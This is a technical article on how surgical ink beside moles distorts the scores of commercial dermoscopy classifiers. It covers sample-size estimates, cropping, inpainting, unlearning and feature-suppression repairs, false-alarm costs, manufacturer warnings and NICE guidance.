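An effect as large as the one at Heidelberg is easy to detect, but a newer device might react less strongly. Suppose ink turns 12% of nevi into false alarms and another 2% change from malignant to benign. The share of verdicts that change is *s* = 0.14, and the net change is *d* = 0.10. The number of nevi needed is approximately

*n* = [1.96 √*s* + 0.84 √(*s* − *d*²)]² / *d*².

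The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, so the test would detect an effect of this size four times out of five. The square roots are 0.374 and 0.361, so the sum in brackets is 0.733 + 0.303, or 1.036. Squaring this and dividing by 0.01 gives just over 107, so the test needs about 108 nevi, almost exactly the number in the 2019 study.

The formula leaves out the continuity correction. A team using the corrected statistic would need about 127 nevi for the same power.

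| Benign to malignant | Malignant to benign | Nevi needed |
|---|---|---|
| 38% | 0% | 19 |
| 12% | 2% | 108 |
| 14% | 4% | 139 |
| 7% | 2% | 281 |

The third row has the same net change as the second but more random changes in both directions. It may be more realistic, since a 7.5% rate of changed verdicts, split equally, already means nearly 4% in each direction. In the last row, the numbers grow quickly because the effect is small. A study of 100 nevi that found no significant effect of ink could easily have missed a rise of 5 percentage points in false alarms.

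Pairing greatly reduces the number of nevi needed. A team comparing marked nevi with different, unmarked ones would need about 260 in each group to detect a rise in false alarms from 16% to 26%. Using scores instead of verdicts would reduce the number further. McNemar's test doesn't count a nevus whose score rises from 0.10 to 0.45, because its verdict stays the same, but a paired comparison of *z* would use that change. The verdicts are still worth reporting because doctors act on them.

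For melanomas, the same formula applies with the directions reversed. Suppose that, of all the melanomas tested, a classifier caught 20% only without ink and 2% only with ink. The net loss from ink would be 18 points, the same as the gap in the ISIC challenge. About 51 melanomas would be enough to detect this loss, more than twice as many as the Heidelberg team had. Melanomas with middling scores are uncommon, so several hospitals would probably have to combine their cases to find that many.

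## Can the effect of ink be removed?

Researchers have reduced the effect of ink in several research networks, but they did not test their methods on Moleanalyzer-Pro, whose network is proprietary. A developer can alter the photograph before the network scores it, change how the network is trained, or alter the network after training, but a clinic that has bought a finished product can only alter the photograph.

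### Cropping by program

Cropping by hand left only three false alarms among the 107 Heidelberg nevi. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei object that manual cropping is slow and expensive because it requires an experienced dermatologist to avoid cutting away useful detail.

A program could crop instead. It would need an outline of the lesion and a map of the ink, and it would look for a square that contains the whole lesion but no ink. Such a square does not always exist. If a doctor draws a ring of radius *r* around a round lesion of radius *a*, the largest square inside the ring has sides of *r*√2, and the lesion fits only if

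*r*√2 ≥ 2*a*, or *r* ≥ 1.41*a*.

An ink ring around a mole 5 mm across can be cropped out only if it is at least 1 mm from the mole's edge. If a surgeon has drawn dots right along the edge of a lesion, as some do for basal cell carcinoma, there is no room to crop.

Ink can also make the lesion's outline inaccurate. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei note that artefacts often interfere with programs that trace lesions. If such a program traces a ring of ink as the lesion's border, the crop will keep the ink and remove only the skin outside the ring.

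### Drawing the ink masks

A program has to find ink before it can crop it out or erase it. For this purpose, Wegley and colleagues published a mask (a map of which pixels are ink) for each of the 621 inked pictures they found in the ISIC 2019 training set.

An annotator drew each mask by hand in an image editor such as Photoshop or GIMP. The annotator laid a partly transparent black layer over the photograph, traced each ink mark with a bright green brush, and then made the black layer opaque, which left green marks on a black background. The published version of each mask has the same resolution as its photograph and uses a pixel value of 255 for ink and 0 for everything else.

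The annotators met regularly to agree on how to tell ink from debris. Three reviewers then checked the ink masks independently and settled disagreements with senior investigators. Wegley and colleagues do not report how closely two people's tracings of the same mark matched, which would matter most for faint or smudged lines.

Developers could use the masks to train a program that finds ink in new pictures, although 621 examples in five colours is a small training set. They could also cut out real marks and paste them beside other lesions, or measure how much of a heat map falls on ink. If they also had outlines of the lesions, they could count how often ink touches the lesion, in which case cropping cannot work. The paper presents the masks but does not test a classifier on them.

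### Filling in the ink

A program can use a mask to blank out the ink or replace it with something that looks like skin. Blanking is cruder because it turns a violet ring into a black or grey ring of the same shape, which could still affect a network that responds to rings.

Filling in, or inpainting, estimates the missing pixels from those around them. In one of the simplest versions, the program gives each missing pixel the average value of its four neighbours,

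*u* = ¼(*u*<sub>above</sub> + *u*<sub>below</sub> + *u*<sub>left</sub> + *u*<sub>right</sub>),

and repeats the calculation until the values settle. On plain skin, this leaves a smooth patch with slightly too little texture. If the mask misses the faint edge of a pen line, though, violet from that edge spreads into the patch.

Ink on the lesion is a much harder case. A line 1 mm wide across the middle of a 5 mm mole covers about a quarter of the mole. Averaging would replace any dots, streaks or blue-grey veil under the line with a blend of the colours on either side. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) warn in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* that artefacts in general can overlap the parts of an image that matter for the diagnosis, so masking them may delete important information.

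A more advanced program could replace the ink with realistic pigment, but this might be worse. Where the ink is opaque, the photograph contains no information about the pigment underneath, so the program would have to invent it. If it were trained mainly on nevi, it could draw a regular, harmless-looking pattern across a melanoma, with no sign to the doctor or the classifier that the pattern was invented.

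The Heidelberg pictures would allow a direct test of filling. If filling works, the filled picture should score about the same as the picture of clean skin. A researcher should also fill patches of the same size and shape in the clean pictures, to check whether filling itself changes the score.

### A network biased on purpose

Developers can change how a classifier is trained without editing the photograph. The simplest change is to make ink equally common in images of every diagnosis, as Pfau and colleagues did with their close-ups. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei instead increased the imbalance to test whether a network can avoid using a cue that helps it classify its training images.

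The researchers began with 35,574 pictures from the 2017 and 2020 ISIC challenges, whose pictures contain more artefacts than those from other years. They used a program to search for ink colours, then corrected its results by hand because it had missed some marks. They then deleted the marked benign pictures, which left ink only beside malignant lesions, and duplicated the marked malignant ones.

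They chose EfficientNet-B3, a CNN already trained on everyday photographs, as the classifier. Of the designs they considered, its performance was closest to the published figures for Moleanalyzer-Pro.

They then retrained the network with two "unlearning" methods and a hybrid of them. In all three, the network first turns the picture into a list of numbers, called features. One small set of calculations, called a head, uses the features to give a diagnosis, and a second head uses them to predict whether the picture contains ink. Training adjusts the second head to detect ink more accurately while changing the features to make ink harder to detect. If the features end up containing no information about ink, the diagnosis cannot depend on it.

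### Learning Not to Learn

Kim and colleagues published this method in 2019. Let *q* be the ink head's estimate of the chance that a picture contains ink. The ink head learns in the usual way, by reducing its penalty *L*<sub>ink</sub>, which has the same form as the penalty for a wrong diagnosis. The rest of the network minimises

*L*<sub>diagnosis</sub> + λ[*q* ln *q* + (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *q*)] − μ*L*<sub>ink</sub>,

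averaged over the training pictures. The weights λ and μ set how much hiding the ink counts compared with getting the diagnosis right.

The minus sign before the last term means that training favors features that make the ink head less accurate. In practice, a gradient reversal layer between the features and the ink head does this. The layer passes the features forward unchanged, but during backpropagation it multiplies the ink head's gradient by a negative number, so the features change in the direction that makes ink harder to predict. The diagnosis head's gradient reaches the features without being reversed.

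The middle term rewards uncertainty, falling from −0.33 when *q* is 0.9 to its minimum of −0.69 when *q* is 0.5. This is useful because the last term alone would also reward features that made the ink head confidently wrong. Those features would still contain the ink information, since reversing the answers of a head that always says "ink" for clean pictures and "no ink" for marked ones would make every answer correct.

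### Turning a Blind Eye

Alvi and colleagues' method, also from 2019, aims for uncertainty throughout. It uses a confusion loss, which for two possible answers is

*L*<sub>conf</sub> = −½[ln *q* + ln(1 − *q*)].

The loss, −½[ln *q* + ln(1 − *q*)], is lowest, at 0.69, when *q*, the ink head's predicted probability of ink, is 0.5. It rises to 1.20 when *q* is 0.9 or 0.1 and to 2.31 when *q* is 0.99 or 0.01, so the network gains nothing by making the ink head wrong.

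Training alternates between two steps because their aims conflict. In one step, the ink head learns to detect ink from the current features. In the other, the network minimises *L*<sub>diagnosis</sub> + α*L*<sub>conf</sub>, where α is another weight, which changes the features until the ink head does no better than chance. The hybrid method keeps the confusion loss and adds the gradient reversal layer from Learning Not to Learn.

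None of the methods can fully remove the effect of ink when the training set is this skewed. Only malignant images contain ink, so a classifier head given only the diagnosis could predict ink better than chance. To remove all information about ink, the network would also have to remove some of the information that distinguishes malignant from benign lesions.

### Scores on the Heidelberg pictures

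The table shows each version's results on the Heidelberg lesions, averaged over six training runs. Accuracy is the share of all lesions classified correctly at a threshold of 0.5.

| Training | AUC, clean skin | AUC, ink | Accuracy, clean skin | Accuracy, ink |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 0.990 | 0.902 | 90.3% | 85.3% |
| Learning Not to Learn | 0.991 | 0.957 | 91.8% | 90.6% |
| Turning a Blind Eye | 0.998 | 0.917 | 92.8% | 83.6% |
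| Hybrid | 0.998 | 0.949 | 92.7% | 91.5% |

The unlearning method Learning Not to Learn had the highest AUC on the marked pictures. It reduced the AUC gap between clean and marked pictures from 0.088 to 0.034, removing about three fifths of the effect. There are 2,461 possible pairs of a melanoma and a nevus. On marked pictures, the nevus scored higher than the melanoma in about 241 of these pairs before unlearning and about 106 after, compared with 22 on clean pictures.

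The hybrid did almost as well, and the difference is smaller than the variation between training runs. Turning a Blind Eye raised the AUC on marked pictures by only 0.015, which may be due to chance. At a threshold of 0.5, it classified fewer marked lesions correctly than the network without unlearning, and its accuracy varied considerably between runs.

None of the methods reduced diagnostic performance on clean skin in this test. But the lesions are easy to classify (the AUC was 0.990 without unlearning), so a moderate loss might not show up.

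The artificial bias also differs from the real one. Moleanalyzer-Pro classified 112 of the 130 lesions (86%) correctly on clean skin and 72 (55%) with ink. Without unlearning, the deliberately biased network's accuracy fell only from 90% to 85%, although its AUC dropped further than the device's. Ink disrupted the network's ranking of the lesions but moved far fewer of them across the threshold than it did for the device. A method that corrects this network may therefore work better or worse on a device whose main problem was false positives.

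It could also fail if the device reacts to ink because the violet colour resembles the blue-grey veil of some melanomas. The features for ink and veil would then overlap, and training the network to suppress the ink features would also weaken its response to the veil.

### Unlearning ink without the added bias

The appendix to Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei's paper gives some results from training on the original ISIC pictures, with no marked pictures removed or copied. These tests used another network design, ResNeXt-101, and three other collections. Some of the pictures were dermoscopic and others ordinary close-ups. All scores are AUCs, and the last row is a simple average of the five above it.

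| Test pictures | No unlearning | Learning Not to Learn | Turning a Blind Eye | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas, dermoscopic | 0.819 | 0.737 | 0.788 | 0.758 |
| Atlas, close-up | 0.616 | 0.589 | 0.658 | 0.583 |
| Asan, close-up | 0.768 | 0.631 | 0.768 | 0.679 |
| MClass, dermoscopic | 0.853 | 0.731 | 0.889 | 0.819 |
| MClass, close-up | 0.744 | 0.799 | 0.851 | 0.774 |
| Average | 0.760 | 0.697 | 0.791 | 0.723 |

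The methods rank in nearly the reverse of their order on the marked Heidelberg pictures. Learning Not to Learn had resisted ink best, but it did worse than the unaltered network on four of the five sets. Only Turning a Blind Eye, which had hardly helped with ink, had a higher average than the unaltered network.

These figures are better evidence of unlearning's drawbacks than of its benefits, because the tests did not compare the same lesions with and without ink. The two MClass sets contain only 20 malignant lesions each, so differences of a few hundredths there mean little. The loss of 0.137 on the 852 Asan pictures is harder to attribute to chance. Unlearning may have removed useful information along with information about the ink, or the training settings, which the researchers had tuned for the network without unlearning, may have suited this method badly.

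Bissoto and colleagues had already tested the same method, Learning Not to Learn, in 2020. They gave one network seven extra heads, one for each kind of artefact, and concluded that the method was not ready for the task. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei reply that one bad head may have impaired the others. Their own results with two heads partly support this. A network with one head for ink and one for camera type did better than the unaltered network on all five sets in one version and worse on all five in another. A network with only the camera head had the best average, so the ink head was not the source of the improvement.

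The published results on the Heidelberg lesions all come from models trained on skewed data, although the unaltered ISIC images would be the natural starting point for such a test. These results show that unlearning can weaken a strong, artificial link between ink and diagnosis, but not what it does when ink is rare and only weakly linked to the diagnosis, as in the ISIC archive.

### Finding marks in a large training set

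Unlearning requires someone to label every training picture as with or without ink. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei point out that people without medical training can do this quickly, but Moleanalyzer-Pro's training set has more than 120,000 pictures.

Pahde and colleagues (2025) describe a way to reduce the work. A person first collects a small set of pictures with the artefact and a set without it. The trained network turns each picture into a list of internal values, **a**, and a simple classifier finds the direction **h** in which the two groups differ. Researchers call **h** a concept activation vector. Every other picture then gets a score,

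*s* = **h** · **a**,

the same kind of product as in the MONET audit. A high score suggests that the picture contains the artefact. A person inspects the highest-scoring pictures, corrects their labels and has the program recalculate **h**, and can repeat this as often as needed.

The same vector can show where the artefact lies. The program traces *s* back to the pixels that contributed most to it and turns the resulting heat map into a mask. These masks can be poor. For an artificial dark frame, the network responded mostly to the frame's inner border, so the masks missed much of the dark area. Comparing the automatic masks with the hand-drawn ones from Wegley and colleagues would show how well the method outlines ink.

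### Penalising heat on the ink

A developer can also repair a network that has already been trained. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Reveal to Revise* on VGG-16, an older CNN design, which they had trained on the ISIC 2019 pictures. They identified the pictures, and the parts of them, that most strongly activated individual units in the network. One group of these pictures showed skin markers, so the network had learned to detect the markers.

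The researchers made masks of the marks automatically and retrained only the network's last layers, with an extra penalty for sensitivity to the masked pixels. The penalty is

**g** · **m** / (‖**g**‖ ‖**m**‖).

Here **g** lists the heat of each pixel, calculated in much the same way as for the Heidelberg heat maps. The mask **m** has a 1 for each ink pixel and a 0 elsewhere, and ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. The penalty is 0 if no ink pixel affects the output and 1 if only the ink pixels affect it, and all do so equally. The method is called Right for the Right Reason.

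To test the result, the team cut marks out of some pictures and pasted them onto others. The retrained network's heat maps had 13.1% of their intensity on the marks, down from 18.4%, but its diagnoses hardly improved.

| VGG-16 | Accuracy, original pictures | Accuracy, pasted marks |
|---|---|---|
| Before the repair | 80.1% | 71.8% |
| After the repair | 80.0% | 72.2% |

Pasted marks had lowered accuracy by 8.3 percentage points, and the repair recovered 0.4 points. After two more rounds, in which the researchers also penalised sensitivity to plasters and rulers, accuracy with pasted marks was still only 72.4%.

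Some of the loss may be impossible to repair because a pasted mark can cover the lesion, as the researchers note. Retraining only the last layers may also not have been enough, since the earlier layers still passed on whatever they had detected. But the result also fits a known weakness of heat maps, which measure sensitivity to single pixels rather than to the whole mark. Lower heat map values are therefore poor evidence that a repair has worked.

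### Removing the direction of ink

Another repair needs no retraining. It uses a concept activation vector for ink, here called **v** and scaled to a length of 1, and changes the network's internal values for each picture from **a** to

**a** − **v**[**v** · (**a** − **z**)],

where **z** is the average of **a** over pictures without ink. The formula leaves everything else alone but gives every picture the same value in the direction of ink, namely the average for ink-free pictures.

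Suppose the average value is 1 and a marked nevus has a value of 7. The correction sets it to 1, as intended. But a clean melanoma with a blue-grey veil might have a value of 4 along the same direction, because the network represents veil and ink similarly. The correction also sets that value to 1, which may remove a reason for calling the lesion malignant.

In *Reactive Model Correction*, Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (2024) measured this kind of damage. They removed the directions for skin markers, plasters and bright reflections from three networks trained on the ISIC 2019 pictures. They also tried a more cautious version that corrects the network only if a detector finds the artefact and the network predicts a diagnosis linked to it. The table shows accuracy on ordinary test pictures.

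| Network and test pictures | No correction | Correction on every picture | Correction only when triggered |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, no artefact | 83.3% | 61.0% | 83.0% |
| VGG-16, no artefact | 79.5% | 63.8% | 79.2% |
| EfficientNet-B0, no artefact | 85.3% | 51.5% | 84.4% |
| ResNet-18, artefact | 80.4% | 80.4% | 80.4% |
| VGG-16, artefact | 78.6% | 76.8% | 83.9% |
| EfficientNet-B0, artefact | 83.9% | 60.7% | 58.9% |

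Correcting every picture greatly reduced accuracy on those without artefacts, and the cautious version avoided nearly all of this loss. On pictures with artefacts, the cautious version left one network's accuracy unchanged, improved another's slightly and lowered the third's by 25 percentage points.

The percentages in the lower half are all consistent with a set of 56 pictures, so the improvement for VGG-16 amounts to three lesions and the loss for EfficientNet-B0 to 14. Some loss is expected because the test and training pictures come from the same collection, so the correction removes a cue that still works on the test pictures. The results also combine three artefacts, so they do not show how the correction affected pictures with ink alone.

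Bareeva and colleagues report that skin markers in the 2019 set are linked to nevi and benign keratoses, so their correction for ink starts only when the network predicts one of those two diagnoses. It would not have prevented any of the false alarms in Heidelberg, where ink raised the melanoma scores of nevi. A developer has to know which way ink shifts a network's scores before choosing which predictions trigger the correction.

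Pahde and colleagues (2025), from the same institute, instead describe the skin markers in the 2019 set as lying beside malignant lesions. Both descriptions could be true. In the challenge's test pictures, pen marks seem to have been more common beside nevi than melanomas, but more common still beside basal cell carcinomas, which are malignant. If the training pictures are similar, ink is associated with nevi when they are compared with melanomas alone, but with malignancy when they are compared with all cancers.

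### Switching off five features in DermFM-Zero

A more recent repair works on smaller parts of a network. *DermFM-Zero* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a dermatology foundation model trained on more than four million skin images and image-text pairs. The model's internal values are hard to interpret individually because a single value may respond to several unrelated things.

The researchers therefore trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites those values as a list eight times as long, in which most entries are zero. Its training minimises

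reconstruction error + λ(|*z*<sub>1</sub>| + |*z*<sub>2</sub>| + …),

where the *z* values are the entries of the long list. The first part requires that the original values can be recovered from the list. The second part charges for every entry that is not zero, so each entry tends to specialise in one visual pattern, such as blue globules or a pigment network. A simple classifier can then make its diagnosis from these entries.

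To remove the effect of pen marks, the team found the five entries that responded most strongly to the marks and suppressed those entries whenever the classifier scored a picture. Neither the foundation model nor the classifier needed retraining.

For the test, the researchers built a link between ink and melanoma into a set of 723 ISIC pictures. In the 477 training pictures, all the melanomas and none of the other lesions had pen marks. The researchers reversed this in the 246 test pictures. They built similar sets for rulers and hair. Across the three artefacts, suppressing five entries raised the AUC by 12% to 38%.

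A gain of at least 12% for pen marks is substantial, but the reversed test makes large gains easier to achieve. A classifier that relied on ink alone would have an AUC of 0 on these images, because it would score every marked benign lesion above every clean melanoma. Even partial reliance on ink would considerably lower the starting AUC. If the percentages are relative, a 12% gain would raise a starting AUC of 0.60 to only 0.67, and a 38% gain would raise it to 0.83.

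The marked and unmarked test pictures also show different lesions, so the experiment cannot show whether a marked nevus now gets the score it would have had on clean skin. Nor does it show how the suppression affects melanomas with violet or blue-grey areas. The researchers chose the five entries by how strongly they responded to pen marks, but an entry that responds strongly to ink can also respond strongly to a veil.

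Researchers could answer the question about nevi with the Heidelberg pictures. With the five entries suppressed, a marked nevus should score the same as it does on clean skin, and the clean picture's score should barely change. To answer the question about melanomas, they would need a different set of pictures, with many clean melanomas that have a blue-grey veil, scored with and without the five entries suppressed.

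## What do false alarms from ink cost, and how are marked lesions handled?

Ink lowered specificity to 45.8% in the Heidelberg test, but that figure alone does not tell a doctor how far to trust an alarm. The doctor also needs to know how common melanoma is among the lesions tested. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of alarms that turn out to be melanomas. If π is the share of tested lesions that are melanomas,

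PPV = sensitivity × π / [sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)].

The table applies the Heidelberg results to an imaginary clinic that tests 1,000 lesions, of which 50 (5%) are melanomas and 950 are nevi. The last row shows how much the PPV varies across the 95% confidence interval for specificity.

| | Clean skin | With ink | Cropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanomas caught | 48 | 50 | 50 |
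| False alarms | 151 | 515 | 27 |
| PPV | 24% | 9% | 65% |
| Range of PPV | 17–33% | 8–11% | 40–84% |

The clinic would follow up about four alarms for each melanoma it found if the skin were clean, and about 11 if every lesion had ink beside it. If only a tenth of the lesions had ink, the PPV would be about 20%, so a clinic that marks few lesions before photographing them might never notice a problem.

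### Clinics with other kinds of moles

The Heidelberg nevi were mostly moles that nobody wanted to remove, and few clinics would test a mix of such moles and 5% melanomas. FotoFinder intends Moleanalyzer-Pro for lesions that already look atypical, when a dermatologist wants more information before deciding on a biopsy. Atypical-looking nevi probably cause more false alarms than the Heidelberg nevi, even on unmarked skin.

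A clinic that tests nearly every mole has the opposite problem, because melanomas are rare among them. In *Over-Detection of Melanoma-Suspect Lesions by a CE-Certified Smartphone App*, Jahn, Navarini and colleagues (2022) followed 114 high-risk patients in Basel, 59 of whom had already had a melanoma. The team mainly studied a phone app, but also scored all 1,204 lesions with FotoFinder's software, which flagged 47, including five of the six melanomas that pathologists found.

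That is a false alarm rate of about 3.5%, far below the 16% for unmarked lesions in Heidelberg. But only about 11% of the alarms were known melanomas, because melanomas made up 0.5% of the lesions. If ink had turned another 38% of the benign lesions into false alarms, as it did in Heidelberg, that share would have fallen to about 1%. The effect on these ordinary moles could well be smaller, since many may score too low for ink to lift them over the threshold.

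Counting only scores above 0.5 also misses some of the effect of ink. NICE's *Artificial Intelligence technologies for assessing skin lesions selected for referral* (2024) describes scores from 0 to 0.2 as "inconspicuous". If ink raises a nevus's score from 0.10 to 0.40, the result is not a false alarm by the 2019 definition, but the score is no longer in the range that would reassure a doctor.

### From an alarm to an operation

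A false alarm does the patient little harm if the doctor overrules it. In Basel, dermatologists assessed the lesions first without the scores and then with them. After seeing the scores, they decided to remove only three more lesions, all of which proved benign.

The study also shows what can happen when a score is enough to justify removal. Its rules allowed excision if the dermatologist suspected a lesion or if either of two computer systems flagged it. Pathologists examined 61 lesions, although the dermatologists had initially suspected only nine. Of the other 52, one was a melanoma and 51 were not, though some of those 51 may have been removed at the patient's request.

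Miller and colleagues found something similar in the studies they reviewed. Specificity ranged from 54.4% to 98.3% for commercial classifiers working alone, and from a narrower 83.7% to 87.3% in the three studies of clinicians working with a device. Doctors may filter out many of a classifier's mistakes, but the studies used different lesions, and these figures do not measure how doctors respond to false alarms caused by ink.

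The consequences differ when software sorts referrals. DERM, made by the London company Skin Analytics, assesses photographs of patients urgently referred by general practitioners for suspected skin cancer. According to NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025), a patient whose lesion DERM labels benign leaves the urgent pathway with advice on what to watch for. If DERM labels it cancer or pre-cancer, a dermatologist reviews the case remotely.

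A false alarm from DERM therefore leads first to a review, which costs the health service £8.20. If ink affected DERM as strongly as it affected Moleanalyzer-Pro, 1,000 marked nevi would produce about 380 extra reviews, costing roughly £3,100. The dermatologists' time matters more than the money. NICE reports a backlog of 441,000 dermatology appointments in England in July 2024 and notes that urgent referrals delay care for people with painful inflammatory skin diseases. False alarms would add to these delays.

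A missed melanoma would be worse than a false alarm, since the patient could leave the urgent pathway without a doctor looking at the picture. The Heidelberg test showed no sign that ink causes such misses, but the 2019 ISIC challenge leaves open the possibility that it does in other classifiers. Nobody appears to have published a test of whether ink causes either error in DERM.

### A second opinion that repeats the first

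A doctor who is unsure about a mole may mark it for removal, photograph it and use the device for a second opinion. If the ink raises the score, the increase reflects the doctor's own suspicion but looks like independent evidence.

If a doctor puts the chance of melanoma at 20%, the odds are 0.25, and an alarm multiplies them by sensitivity / (1 − specificity). In the Heidelberg figures, this factor is 6.0 for clean skin, which raises the chance of melanoma to 60%, but only 1.8 for inked skin, which raises it to 32%. A doctor who applied the clean-skin figures to an alarm on a marked mole would think melanoma nearly twice as likely as it is.

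Both percentages are probably too high for a mole that already looks suspicious, because the classifier and the doctor may misread the same features. Ink accounts for the difference between the two percentages.

This doctor marked the lesion because it looked suspicious, and the mark raised the score. It makes no difference to the doctor whether the classifier learned about ink from its training images or reacts to the violet colour.

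The repetition is harder to spot when two doctors are involved. A general practitioner circles a mole and refers the patient to a dermatologist, who photographs the mole with the circle still visible. If the circle produced the high score, the score and the referral letter both reflect the general practitioner's concern, even though they look like two separate reasons to worry.

### Has anyone come to harm?

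No published case appears to describe a patient who had an unnecessary operation or a late diagnosis because ink changed a classifier's score. The closest examples are the false alarms on unchanged moles that prompted the 2019 experiment, and the dermatologists recognised those as errors.

The lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that harm is rare. Most lesions that doctors remove on suspicion of melanoma are benign, so when a pathology report comes back benign after an alarm, the removal looks like ordinary caution. To trace the alarm to ink, someone would have to notice the ink in the photograph and score an unmarked picture of the same mole, but a new picture can't be taken once the mole has been removed.

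Reporting schemes are unlikely to fill the gap. In Britain, doctors and patients can report problems with medical devices through the Yellow Card scheme, and both NICE and the manufacturer of DERM direct users to it. But a doctor has to suspect that the device contributed to a problem before reporting it, and an extra scar with a reassuring pathology result gives little reason for suspicion.

FotoFinder's manual warns in general terms that a user who bases the diagnosis solely on the software may cause unnecessary or delayed treatment. Jahn and colleagues also count anxiety among the harms of over-detection. This can begin as soon as a patient hears about a high score, even if the doctor then decides against surgery.

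### Photograph first, mark afterwards

In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, Winkler and colleagues advise doctors to keep surgical ink out of pictures that a classifier will analyse. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei accept that this would solve the problem but call it "highly unrealistic" to change the habits of every dermatologist. They add that giving up such visual aids could worsen dermatologists' own work.

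This objection is strong against a ban on marking but weaker against marking the lesion later. A doctor can take the dermoscopic picture on clean skin, check that it is sharp, and request the score before marking the lesion. If the surgeon needs a record of the site, the doctor can then take a second photograph from further away, showing the mark and a landmark on the body, and send it to the surgeon. Only clinics that use a classifier have to adopt this routine.

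It will still fail in some situations:

- An archive may hold only a marked picture of a lesion that a surgeon has since removed, so nobody can take another.
- A referring doctor may send a marked photograph to a specialist who never meets the patient. The specialist can ask for a new one, but the patient may have to make another trip.
- The patient may arrive with ink already on the skin, and surgical ink is meant to survive washing.
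- One person may choose the lesions and another may photograph them. A dot beside each chosen mole is then the obvious way to avoid a mix-up.

In the Basel study, dermatologists pointed out any suspicious lesions under 3 mm, and medical students and a study nurse later carried out the whole-body imaging. The published methods do not explain how the dermatologists showed the imaging staff which small lesions they meant. A numbered overview photograph would show this without ink, but on a back with 100 moles it is slower than using a pen.

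If nobody can retake a marked picture, the safest course is not to score it. A doctor who crops out the ink instead should treat a low score with caution, because no manufacturer appears to have published accuracy figures for pictures cropped this way.

### What manufacturers tell users

The clearest warning is in Skin Analytics' *Instructions For Use* (2026) for version 5.0 of DERM, which states that pictures should not contain external objects or markers, such as felt-tip marker, stickers and rulers, because these could impair the assessment. The company also rules out immersion fluid, which some doctors put between the dermatoscope and the skin, because it can also leave artefacts.

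DERM does not seem to enforce the rule about markers. Before analysing a picture, it checks that the picture shows skin, is the expected type of image and is neither too dark nor too blurred. A sharp, well-lit picture of a mole inside a violet ring could pass these checks. DERM then locates the lesion but also uses information from the whole dermoscopic image, which would include the ring.

Skin Analytics allows health services to act on DERM's result without a clinician's review, and it allows patients to take the pictures themselves if the service authorises them. Without that review, the person taking the picture may be the only one able to notice the ink. When a lesion passes the threshold for more than one diagnosis, DERM returns the most serious. If ink pushed the melanoma score over its threshold, a correct "benign" result with equal confidence would not cancel the false alarm.

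FotoFinder's June 2024 manual is less direct. Its 30 mm rule on markings clearly covers surgical ink if read literally, but the only example is tattoos. A doctor who thinks of a tattoo as permanent and a pen line as part of the examination could miss that the rule also applies to ink. The manual's list of foreseeable misuse mentions body hair, visible tattoos and lesions of the wrong size, but not pens.

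Skinive, which sells an app called Skinive.MD, tells users not to scan a lesion if there are foreign objects around it, such as tattoos, creams or hair. This rule would also cover surgical ink, though the examples don't mention it.

| Product | Warning about the surroundings | Pen ink named? |
|---|---|---|
| DERM 5.0 | No external objects or markers in the image | Yes, as felt-tip marker |
| Moleanalyzer-Pro 6.1 | No markings within 30 mm | No, only tattoos |
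| Skinive.MD | No foreign objects around the lesion | No, only tattoos, creams and hair |

These warnings conflict with other advice on photography. NHS Lothian's *Image Capture Guidance*, from a Scottish health board, suggests placing a ruler beside the skin problem where appropriate, so that the dermatologist can judge its size. That is sensible when a person will assess the photograph, but the same photograph would break the rules for DERM. A clinic that sends images to both dermatologists and DERM needs two pictures, and its staff need to know which one to upload.

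A program that detects ink and asks for another photograph would protect patients better than a sentence in a manual. It would only have to recognise that ink is present, not erase it or find its exact outline. It would make mistakes, and asking for a new picture would not help with archived images, but the doctor would know why the score was missing.

### NICE's conditions for DERM

NICE's 2025 guidance allows the health service in England to use DERM for three years while the company gathers more evidence. Services must monitor its accuracy regularly and have a health professional review the results of people with black or brown skin. NICE reviewed the guidance in March 2026, updated the plan for gathering evidence and left the recommendations unchanged.

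The recommendations do not mention ink. They call for evidence on accuracy, the number of face-to-face appointments and the proportion of referred lesions that DERM can assess. That proportion could show how often ink is a problem if clinics record ink as a reason for rejecting a picture. If they upload marked pictures instead, the overall accuracy figures will not show the effect of ink separately.

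NICE assessed Moleanalyzer-Pro at an earlier stage but left it out of the 2025 guidance because it is meant to inform biopsy decisions, not to sort urgent referrals. The overview the committee received in January 2024 lists 19 studies of the two products, including several by Winkler and colleagues, but not their 2019 experiment with ink. The reviewers had limited their main analysis to prospective studies, which left only two for Moleanalyzer-Pro, with 184 and 188 cases. This is a reasonable way to estimate accuracy in practice, but it gives little weight to experiments designed to make a device fail.

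According to the same overview, the online version of Moleanalyzer-Pro's classifier updates continuously and the offline version once a year, whereas DERM's classifier changes only when the company releases a new version. A clinic using the online version of Moleanalyzer-Pro cannot assume that an ink test from a few months earlier still applies.

### Ink in accuracy trials

It is often unclear whether trials of commercial classifiers excluded marked pictures. A trial that followed DERM's current instructions would exclude them, and one that followed FotoFinder's manual should too. Jahn and colleagues list exclusions for very dark skin and acute psychiatric illness, but not for ink. Polesie and colleagues, who studied a research classifier, state that they kept pictures with surgical markings. Apart from the 2019 experiment, no trial of a commercial device seems to report accuracy separately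 for marked lesions.

A trial that leaves out pictures of marked lesions measures accuracy only on unmarked ones. The Heidelberg device's specificity was 84.1% on clean skin and 45.8% with ink, and no one could have predicted the second figure from the first or its confidence interval. A larger trial on clean skin would have narrowed that interval but would not have helped predict the drop.

Keeping a few marked pictures in the trial does not help much either. If a share *q* of the nevi have ink,

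overall specificity = (1 − *q*) × 84.1% + *q* × 45.8%.

Overall specificity would be 83.1% if 2.5% of the nevi had ink beside them, which is about the rate in the ISIC archive, and no reader would find that figure alarming. It would be 72.6% if 30% had ink beside them, but a reader couldn't tell whether ink or difficult lesions were responsible for the lower specificity.

Marked pictures can make a device look better than it is. If the doctors in a trial mark mainly the lesions they suspect, and most of the marked lesions are melanomas, a classifier that gives higher melanoma scores to inked lesions will look more accurate because of the doctors' judgement. It would then do worse in a clinic that photographs lesions before marking them. The trial report therefore has to give the number of marked melanomas and marked nevi, and the results for each.

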